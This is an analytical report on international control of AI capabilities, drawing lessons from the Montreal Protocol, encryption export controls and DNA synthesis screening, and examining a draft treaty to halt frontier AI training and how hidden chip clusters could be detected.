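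An AI version might offer access to chips, or to models running on someone else's servers, in exchange for monitoring. The same problem would arise, because a model gets most of a dangerous ability from general training, as apparently happened with GLM-5.3's hacking skills. Monitoring would also be harder, because an inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample directly, but a test of a model may not reveal everything the model can do.

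### How the Montreal Protocol reached every state

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it reached universal ratification in 2009, according to the World Trade Organization.

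According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included major producers such as the United States, France, Germany and Japan. The treaty therefore covered a large share of production long before most countries had joined.

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why the others followed. A country that stays out of an environmental treaty normally benefits from everyone else's cuts without making its own. The Montreal Protocol changed that by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. The restrictions also protected members by preventing producers from moving to countries that hadn't signed, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains. Because members benefited from enforcing the restrictions, their threat to do so was more believable.

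Here is a simplified version of the reasoning. Giving up CFCs costs a country c and brings it a benefit b from less damage to the ozone layer. Each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider t, and a new member receives a payment m. With k members, an outsider does better by joining if

b + m + t·k > c, or k > (c − b − m)/t

Suppose c is 10, b is 2, t is 0.2 and there are no payments. A country then gains by joining only if there are more than 40 members. Above that number, each new member makes staying out worse for the rest. A payment of 4 lowers the tipping point to 20 members. If a cheap substitute also reduces c to 5, even the first country gains by joining.

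All three levers mattered in practice. In 1990, members set up a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs that the Protocol imposes on developing countries (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). These countries also got more time to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies developed substitutes and wanted to sell them. Cutting CFCs made sense for the United States whatever other countries did. In 1988, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that acting alone would bring benefits more than fifty times the cost, mostly from fewer skin cancers.

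Members of the Montreal Protocol report their production and trade every year. Apparent breaches go first to an Implementation Committee, which examines them and recommends how to bring the country back into compliance. The payments may be the most fragile part of the system. E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol* considers an American withdrawal unlikely but warns that cuts to US international funding could hobble the treaty.

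Trade limits could work for AI chips, which come from even fewer companies than CFCs did. Substitutes would be harder to find. Other chemicals could provide the refrigeration and insulation that CFC buyers wanted, but a government that wants a model for attacking its neighbours' networks wants the dangerous capability itself. The nearest nuclear equivalent of a substitute was the security guarantee, which gave West Germany protection without a bomb of its own but was far more expensive to provide than a new refrigerant.

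### The CFC-11 emissions found in 2018

By 2010, every member was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Old foam would keep leaking it for decades, but emissions should have declined steadily.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that since 2012 the world had been emitting about 13,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than in the preceding decade, an increase of about a quarter. They calculated this from the concentration of CFC-11 in the air, which was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source had to be in the north. Measurements in Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

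In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions, and the researchers used weather models to work backwards to the source. Nobody could locate the source of the remaining increase because large parts of the world had no station near enough. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

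China stepped up its inspections and acted against illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had also returned to about their earlier level.

Every country had joined the treaty, but not all of them complied with it. China had accepted the ban and had reported no such production. The stations detected the breach because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it without China's permission. Even so, the extra emissions had continued for about six years before scientists announced them.

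### Harm that adds up and harm from a single breach

Six years of extra emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year added 78,000 tonnes of CFC-11, or around 1.4 per cent, to the roughly 5.6 million tonnes already in the atmosphere. More remains in the new foam and will leak out later. Sandip Dhomse and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the effect on ozone so far was small, and that ten years of such production would delay the disappearance of the Antarctic ozone hole by a few years.

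The damage was small because it depends on total emissions, so a treaty that limits them can achieve most of its benefit at 90 per cent adherence. Preventing the spread of a released model, however, is a weakest-link problem, meaning that success depends on the least compliant party.

Nuclear weapons fall between the two. A single bomb can destroy a city, so one breach can do enormous harm, but each breach creates only one new arsenal. Building that arsenal also takes years, during which other states can find out and respond.

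| | Illegal CFC-11 | A new nuclear state | Published model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one breach adds | A little more of the same pollution | One more holder of the weapon | A copy for anyone with the hardware |
| Time for others to respond | Decades | Usually years | Days or less |
| Can others undo it? | Largely, by closing the factories | Sometimes, as with South Africa | No |

The time others have to respond to a breach matters as much as the harm it can do. The world has coped with four nuclear holdouts because building a bomb is slow and states that have bombs guard them. Training a frontier model is similar in some ways, but publishing its weights is quick and leaves them unguarded. An AI treaty could therefore tolerate a holdout, as the NPT tolerates Israel, if the holdout protected its weights about as well as states protect their warheads.

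## Encryption and synthetic DNA: two technologies that became cheap

A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to build an enrichment plant or a reactor, and other governments may find it in time. Someone who wants strong encryption needs only an ordinary computer, and a laboratory that wants synthetic DNA can order it online. Both technologies were once so expensive that few institutions had them. The US government tried to restrict encryption as it became cheap, and eventually gave up. Synthetic DNA is still partly controlled. Some companies check their orders and customers, but many of their competitors don't.

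### From mainframes to PGP

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In the mid-twentieth century, the strongest methods ran on special machines, and later on mainframe computers that cost millions of dollars. Until the 1970s, cryptography was largely the work of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Companies sold some encryption, but the best techniques were secret. The US government classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence.

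*Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, traces the end of this monopoly to businesses that saw money in networked computers and a handful of academics who began to study cryptography seriously. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, and a year later three researchers at MIT devised a practical version, RSA. Until then, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. With RSA, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it.

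The recipient picks two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with a number e. The private key is a number d for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For a message m:

- to lock it: c = the remainder when mᵉ is divided by n
- to unlock it: m = the remainder when cᵈ is divided by n

If p is 3 and q is 11, then n is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 will work. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, because 4³ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Decrypting 31 gives 4 again, because 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. Anyone who can split n into p and q can work out d. Splitting n is easy when it is 33 but impractical when it is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each.

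The code for the method is so short that protesters against the export rules printed it on T-shirts. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute includes a picture of one.

Publication changed little at first, because few people owned a computer that could do these calculations quickly. In 1991, fourteen years after RSA, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted email on a personal computer. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally take abroad and scan.

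Commercial encryption was tightly regulated in the early 1990s, but *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the rules as increasingly ineffective, partly because they focused on what crossed the border. Customs officers could inspect a shipment of machines, but they had no practical way to stop a file. The government could no longer keep strong encryption from determined criminals or foreign states.

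It could still influence what large companies sold. For years, most American software for foreign customers used keys of only 40 bits (binary digits). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. *US history of cryptography* recounts that in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. At about 90 billion keys a second, the machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, but trying every 128-bit key would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁰ years.

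American companies mostly complied with the export controls, so their ordinary foreign customers got weak encryption, but anyone willing to look for PGP could get strong encryption. The people the government most wanted to eavesdrop on were probably among the most willing to look.

### Why the government gave up

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists the steps by which the Clinton administration relaxed the rules.

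| Date | What exporters could sell more freely |
|---|---|
| From 1996 | Products with "key recovery", which lets the authorities obtain a spare key, and products for financial institutions |
| 1998 | 56-bit products generally, and stronger ones for American subsidiaries, insurance companies and some other buyers |
| January 2000 | Products with keys of any length, after a technical review, for most buyers outside "terrorist countries" |

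Court cases probably sped up the loosening of encryption controls, which the government had begun in 1996. Two professors, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, argued that the rules violated their right to free speech by preventing them from publishing code. A paper hosted by GIAC, a computer security certification body, says many people saw Bernstein's victory in May 1999 as the beginning of the end for the controls. But the appeals court withdrew its ruling later that year so that more judges could rehear the case.

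Commercial demand fits the dates better. Banks, insurers and American companies with foreign offices got their exemptions first, and they had the most to lose from weak encryption. Industry and privacy groups also lobbied Congress, where five committees considered a bill to promote strong encryption. The January 2000 rules seem to have satisfied industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. France and other democracies also relaxed their own limits by 2000, Giacomello notes in a history of the dispute.

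The controls couldn't work because the costs of encryption were falling and its methods had been published. The government gave up on them when it did because people wanted to shop and bank online. Without that demand, it might well have kept an unenforceable rule for another decade.

### Why losing control did little harm

Key lengths also explain why the failure was not a disaster. Moving from 56 to 128 bits adds work that a user hardly notices, but an eavesdropper who tries every key must do 2⁷² times as much work. Widespread strong encryption makes everyone's messages safer, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it became the basis of online banking and shopping.

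The spread of encryption did some harm. Police lost access to messages they could once have read, and ransomware gangs use encryption to lock their victims' files. But export controls did harm too. In 2015, fifteen years after the controls had stopped serving their purpose, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

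The spread of encryption is good evidence about whether governments can contain cheap software, but poor evidence about what happens when they fail to contain a capability that favours attackers. If a cheap way to break encryption had spread in the 1990s instead, the same controls would have failed for the same reasons, and every bank would have been exposed.

### Is AI more like encryption than like nuclear weapons?

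Some writers on AI proliferation think encryption is the better comparison. AI and encryption are both software, expensive to develop and almost free to copy, and companies want to sell them everywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan also stress that the core techniques for building AI systems are well known.

For a trained model's weights, the comparison is a good one. Z.ai could no more recall GLM-5.3 than Zimmermann could recall PGP.

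The comparison with encryption works badly for training frontier models. A competent programmer can write a working version of RSA in an afternoon from a description of the method, but would need thousands of AI chips for a year to train a frontier model, even with a full description of one. As with enriched uranium, knowing how to do it is not enough, and the chips come from a few suppliers.

RSA also had a period like this, since the method was public for fourteen years before personal computers made it easy for ordinary people to use. Better algorithms are gradually making AI capabilities easier to obtain too. A capability can therefore resemble a nuclear weapon when it is new and later spread like encryption. If somebody publishes the weights, that change happens within hours.

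The politics are also similar. Encryption controls lost support as more businesses came to depend on encryption, and buyers and sellers of AI chips already have far more money at stake. But the software industry of the 1990s could truthfully tell Congress that stronger encryption would make most people safer, whereas nobody can truthfully say that about every AI capability.

### The falling price of DNA

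DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, and their order carries genetic information. Synthesis companies make DNA with the sequence a customer orders. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop drugs, vaccines and gene therapies, but it could also help someone build a dangerous virus without having a sample of it.

In 2002, microbiologists made the poliovirus genome from scratch for $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from a Washington think tank. The cost has thus fallen at least 300-fold in 24 years, or about 1.3-fold a year.

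The fall in synthetic DNA prices has slowed. The company GenScript charged $0.34 per base pair (two matching bases, one on each strand) in 2014, a figure discussed in *On DNA and Transistors*, and advertised $0.15 in August 2026. The median price among four vendors was $0.11, according to BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026).

The cost of training a model like GPT-2, by comparison, fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Governments still haven't finished organising controls on synthetic DNA, though they have had far longer than they are likely to have with any AI capability.

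### Voluntary screening and its market share

A DNA company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, before the US government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

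Five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. The consortium's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* puts the five companies' combined share of world capacity at about 80 per cent. A later statement in SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* gives the same share for a larger membership. Both figures come from the consortium itself.

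Screening coverage looks very different when measured by number of companies instead of capacity. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a world map of more than 700 known providers, of which only 69 have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Even so, screening can cover most of the capacity while few providers do it. Honest customers usually buy from large companies, so most orders may well be screened, but a dishonest customer can choose a provider that doesn't screen.

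The number of companies has grown as well. The trade magazine GEN counted 40 to 50 gene-synthesis companies soon after the consortium began, and IFP counts roughly 200 that make gene-length DNA today. A standard covering most of the industry once needed agreement from only five firms, but would now need it from many more.

Tests have also found gaps in the screening that providers carry out.

IFP blames weak incentives. A company that screens pays for the checks, while the public gets the benefit, and no one is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because a company that skips the checks can deliver faster and charge less. They add that many providers in poorer countries have no national rules to follow, though they do not oppose screening.

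Cheaper customer checks would help. IFP cites a study in which AI cut the cost of each check from $14.04 to $1.18 and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. For a $70 order, the cost falls from 20 per cent of the price to less than 2 per cent. Cheap substitutes for CFCs similarly made joining the Montreal Protocol less of a sacrifice.

### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Anyone with federal funding for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more bases with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check customers' identities, report suspicious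 orders and keep records for eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

| Place | Measure | Who has to comply | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers who want their business | Issued, fully in force from October 2027 |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Every provider selling to American customers | Bill in Congress |
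| Britain | Screening guidance (2024) | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published; the government has made a mandate a priority |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |

Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the EU proposal would allow fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. China has no national screening rule, and IFP says a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are there. However, BGI, a large Chinese provider, belongs to the consortium and says it screens.

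The main change in the United States is that suppliers can no longer simply declare that they screen. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the new verification system. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomes this as real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do the work in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

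The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, which do an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers who serve only private customers do not have to change their practices.

### When one unscreened provider is enough

If one company turns a customer away, the customer can try another. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that companies draw up their own lists of dangerous sequences, so the customer might also hope that another company's list is less complete. If nothing happens to customers after a refusal, screening is a weakest-link problem, because a customer needs only one willing seller anywhere.

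IFP disputes this. It argues that screening also deters people from trying and gives the police a lead when they do, so a refusal is more than an inconvenience. A simplified version of its reasoning shows how much depends on this. Suppose a share C of providers screen, each catches a share E of dangerous orders, and a customer who is caught stops for good with probability D, because of an arrest or a loss of nerve. Otherwise the customer picks another provider at random. The chance of eventually getting the DNA is:

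P = (1 − CE) / (1 − CE(1 − D))

If screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders:

| Providers that screen | No consequences (D = 0) | D = 50% | D = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 11% |

If refused customers face no consequences, they always succeed eventually, even if every company screens, because no company screens perfectly. With consequences, partial coverage has some value, and each additional company adds more value when coverage is already high. The numbers are illustrative, but IFP's own model, built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, supports similar advice. In that model, moving from 10 to 20 per cent coverage achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP therefore proposes a target of 80 per cent by 2030. It publishes the model's steps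 but not the probabilities behind them, so the exact target is less certain than the general pattern.

The calculation also assumes that the customer doesn't know which suppliers screen. If the customer does know, P is 100 per cent unless every supplier screens. IFP calls the necessary uncertainty "strategic ambiguity" and warned in June against publishing lists of companies that screen. The new American policy includes a public list of approved suppliers. Honest researchers need to know where they can buy, but the list may weaken deterrence at suppliers that aren't on it.

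IFP's preferred precedent is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped the police find stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison is a little too favourable, because a car thief steals repeatedly and will probably take a car with a transmitter eventually, whereas someone planning a biological attack needs to succeed only once and may care less about prison.

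### What mandatory screening would do about holdouts

Most proposals for DNA synthesis screening try to make it expensive for companies to stay out, because nobody expects every company to volunteer. The bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover all providers, foreign or domestic, that sell to American customers and subject them to audits and tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA companies signed an open letter for mandatory screening (Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

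The threat of exclusion from the American market is serious for a company. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of worldwide purchases. They think a US mandate could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign companies would screen orders to keep those buyers. According to IFP, a German provider adopted better screening software so that its customers could qualify for American grants.

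But half of all orders is the wrong measure if a dangerous customer can order from a company that isn't covered. The United States has 25 per cent of the companies that provide gene-length DNA, and the EU has 11 per cent. Even with perfect enforcement, mandates that reached only these companies would cover 36 per cent of providers, which is below the range where there is much benefit in IFP's model. Adding China would raise the figure to about 70 per cent. The proposal therefore doesn't need universal compliance, but it probably does need China, or enough Chinese companies that want American customers.

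Zakaria and colleagues worry that strict standards could drive small providers away, so they would start with basic checks and cheap tools everywhere, then raise the standard in stages. This seems sensible for a company that has never thought about screening, but it would do nothing about one that attracts customers by not asking questions.

Partial screening has not yet led to a known disaster, but the difficulty of the laboratory work may be a bigger reason for this than the screening. IFP describes a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Access to mid-2025 chatbots did not substantially help them with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but those with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. If AI makes laboratory skill less of a barrier, society will rely more on screening by the companies that sell DNA.

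### Benchtop machines

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's laboratory. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* describes the machines as increasingly powerful and useful to researchers who don't want to wait for a delivery. Few laboratories own one yet, but IFP expects them to spread and to make longer sequences. Once a laboratory has a machine, no company sees the sequences it makes unless the machine reports them.

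The new American policy requires approved machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the requirement applies only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't oblige them to. IFP notes that building in such controls now is far easier than retrofitting thousands of machines later.

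This is an argument for acting before a technology becomes common, while a few manufacturers still decide what every machine can do. Yet in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) say they know of no one working full-time on securing benchtop machines. They also accept that technical advances may one day make screening less robust than they had hoped, and they have begun to look at other points of control, such as contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

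### Knowledge, products and services

How much compliance a rule needs depends partly on whether it controls knowledge, a physical product or a service.

| | Encryption | Synthetic DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The RSA method | Genome sequences | Training methods, and weights once they are public |
| Physical product | Special machines, then any computer | Benchtop machines and their chemicals | AI chips |
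| Service | Hardly needed | DNA by mail order | Rented chips, and models on a developer's servers |

Knowledge is the hardest to control, because everyone who has it must keep quiet, and after one publication their silence no longer matters. Controlling a product requires its makers and sellers to comply. They are often few, but their influence mostly ends with the sale unless the product has built-in limits. A company that provides a service can check each request and, if necessary, refuse it and tell the police, but a competitor may not check.

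Technology tends to become harder to control as it gets cheaper. Encryption went from machines that the government could license to a method that anyone could run. DNA synthesis is moving more slowly from a service to a machine in the customer's own lab. AI can go straight from a service to information that anyone can copy on the day a developer publishes the weights.

DNA companies can also tell from an order what the customer wants to make, which many AI suppliers cannot. This is partly why IFP prefers controlling DNA to controlling some 200 other possible points, from pipettes to safety cabinets. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can learn something similar from its users' requests. A company that rents out chips generally sees who is paying and how many chips they use, but not whether they are designing a medicine or an attack, so it has to rely more on checks on the customer.

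Those checks could work for frontier training runs with only a few companies taking part, because few can supply tens of thousands of chips. Gene synthesis was in a similar position in 2009, when five firms had most of the capacity. But running GLM-5.3 takes about three H100s, which a customer can buy or rent from many sellers, so AI at that scale shares the DNA industry's problem with small providers. Downloaded models add another problem, because their users don't need to request them again, while anyone who wants a different piece of DNA has to go back to a supplier or a machine and could be noticed each time.

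## A draft treaty to halt frontier training, and who would have to join

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, with fifteen articles and commentary. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until people know how to build such a system safely, possibly for decades. Owners would have to register a cluster of twenty AI chips, which no government yet requires. As a side benefit, the treaty would also limit the spread of lesser capabilities such as hacking.

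### What the draft would ban

The draft has two main training thresholds, plus a lower limit for further training of models that already exist.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
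| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper threshold is below the amount of compute developers already use. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same compute. They would let people keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download.

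To enforce the thresholds, governments would have to find the chips. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Under the treaty text, governments would have 120 days to locate and consolidate all such clusters, but in an appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to take up to two years.

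The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on distributed training and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 researchers, though they estimate that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees.

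An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty. It decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical staff. Inspecting a suspected secret site also requires consensus, so each country could block inspections of its own territory. The draft relies on their intelligence agencies to make up for this, and forbids members to interfere with satellites and other remote monitoring.

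### How long sixteen chips would take

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. They assume about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, which is optimistic but possible with low-precision arithmetic. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumed in earlier calculations, the same runs would take 18 days and five years. The largest cluster that can stay unregistered is therefore too slow to be much use for a banned run, provided algorithms stop improving.

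If they don't stop, the cluster will need less and less time to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The table uses the chip speed from the draft.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Starting now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 731 days | 487 days | 325 days | 217 days |
| 3× | 731 days | 244 days | 81 days | 27 days |
| 10× | 731 days | 73 days | 7 days | 18 hours |

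The draft assumes the threefold rate if research continues freely, and Ho's best guess is tenfold. The lowest rate is an assumption about how much progress would continue under a treaty like this one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) takes that assumption from earlier work by Rahman.

At the threefold rate, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to five after one year, and to less than one chip after three, to keep the training time at two years. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous without such limits. They also worry that another sudden advance like the transformer might give inspectors little warning.

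### How much compliance the draft assumes

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft treaty does not rely on every country volunteering. It needs two willing governments, which would then persuade or force the others to join. By default, members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, so joining would be the easiest way to keep a supply of chips. The Montreal Protocol has similar trade restrictions. If the restrictions failed, members could turn to sanctions and visa bans, then to sabotage, and as a last resort to bombing data centres. A country that left would have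 to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

The treaty could start with about 1 per cent of the world's states, but it needs nearly all capable developers to comply, whether or not their governments join. The two founding members could not ensure this by controlling only their own chips, because other countries had about 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 32,000 of those, or roughly 1 per cent, could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit, in a year.

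Barnett, who bases his analysis on the same draft, says both that restraint must be global and that a few non-complying states might be manageable. The two claims are compatible if every state must be restrained but some can be restrained without joining the treaty. A government can refuse to sign and still build nothing dangerous, because it can't get the chips or fears the consequences. But this works only against some holdouts. Denying chips would probably fail against a country that already had a large stock of them, and threats to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres would be hard to believe.

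Barnett also assumes that the United States and China could each get their allies to join, which he thinks would be harder in a world with more independent powers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, supposes that China and all the NATO countries sign, while some states with much less ability to build frontier AI stay out.

Finke sees these weaker states as a reason to make leaving the treaty easier. He imagines one of them suddenly acquiring enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so he recommends four months' notice for withdrawal instead of the draft's twelve. That would let members respond in time to stay ahead, but it would also give them less protection against each other. A single holdout with a new data centre could then be enough to end the treaty, even if it never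 trained anything dangerous.

### Why the number of untracked chips matters more than their share

A government that has registered 99.9 per cent of the world's AI chips may still have missed enough for a training run. Scher et al. and Barnett both point out that the number of unregistered chips, like the number of smuggled ones, should be compared with the number one training run needs. The table shows how long the unregistered chips would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if one developer had all of them in one place.

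| Share tracked | Untracked, of 20 million | Time | Untracked, of 50 million | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200,000 | 1.4 hours | 500,000 | 34 minutes |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 14 hours | 50,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 6 days | 5,000 | 2.3 days |
| 99.999% | 200 | 58 days | 500 | 23 days |

The world had roughly 20 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and has roughly 50 million today. A tracking system that consistently found 99.9 per cent of them would have missed 20,000 chips then and would miss 50,000 now. Smugglers have probably already brought more than 50,000 into China.

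A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would break the treaty's rules without necessarily producing anything dangerous, so the treaty is less fragile than the table makes it look. If superintelligence took at least 10²⁷ FLOP, 5,000 untracked chips would need more than six years to do that much training. The low threshold gives governments a wide margin for error at first, but better algorithms would eventually eliminate it, which is another reason the draft depends so heavily on its research ban.

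Barnett warns that governments may make the problem worse. A government that expects a treaty has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and one with chips in military data centres may refuse to let anyone count them. He recommends steering small buyers towards renting chips through the cloud instead of owning them, so that more chips stay in a few large buildings.

### What it would take to find the small clusters

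Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate any site with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that sites with fewer than about 100 would be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 is therefore in the range where they are least confident of detection.

Parshall is more optimistic, at least about the United States. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, day and night, which is as much as roughly 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less power at night. Among buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only 6 of a sample of 796 had demand as steady as an AI cluster's. Power companies already have meters that could detect such steady demand, and inspectors could visit the few buildings that stood out.

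British Columbia's power company has done something similar to reduce electricity theft by cannabis growers. Parshall estimates that growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, and each site used roughly as much as a 16-chip cluster. By comparing the power entering each part of the network with the power recorded by customers' meters, the company eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

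That was a great success for a power company, but it would not be enough for this treaty. If 800 such sites remained and each had 16 H100s, they would have 12,800 in total. That many chips in one data centre could complete a banned run in less than a day. They would be much slower if linked over the internet, and catching one site might lead investigators to the others, but a treaty that has to control small numbers of chips would still need to do better than 80 per cent.

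Power data would not reveal every site, so inspectors would also have to visit buildings that looked normal. Parshall finds that in many scenarios the number of visits would be of the same order as the roughly 30,000 that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, makes each year. A rich country could afford that. But the estimate covers only one country, and it does not account for power generated off the grid or address the legal and privacy questions. Other governments would also need a reason to believe the results, since a state that wanted to hide a project could have its own inspectors overlook it.

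### Why running a model is harder to police than training one

The draft treaty tries to stop anyone from training dangerous models, because a finished model needs so few chips to run. Barnett notes that once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run a copy.

Training is also easier to recognise from outside, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips keep fast links among themselves but limit the group to a slow connection with everything else. That connection would be fast enough for text to and from users but too slow for the updates needed in a large training run.

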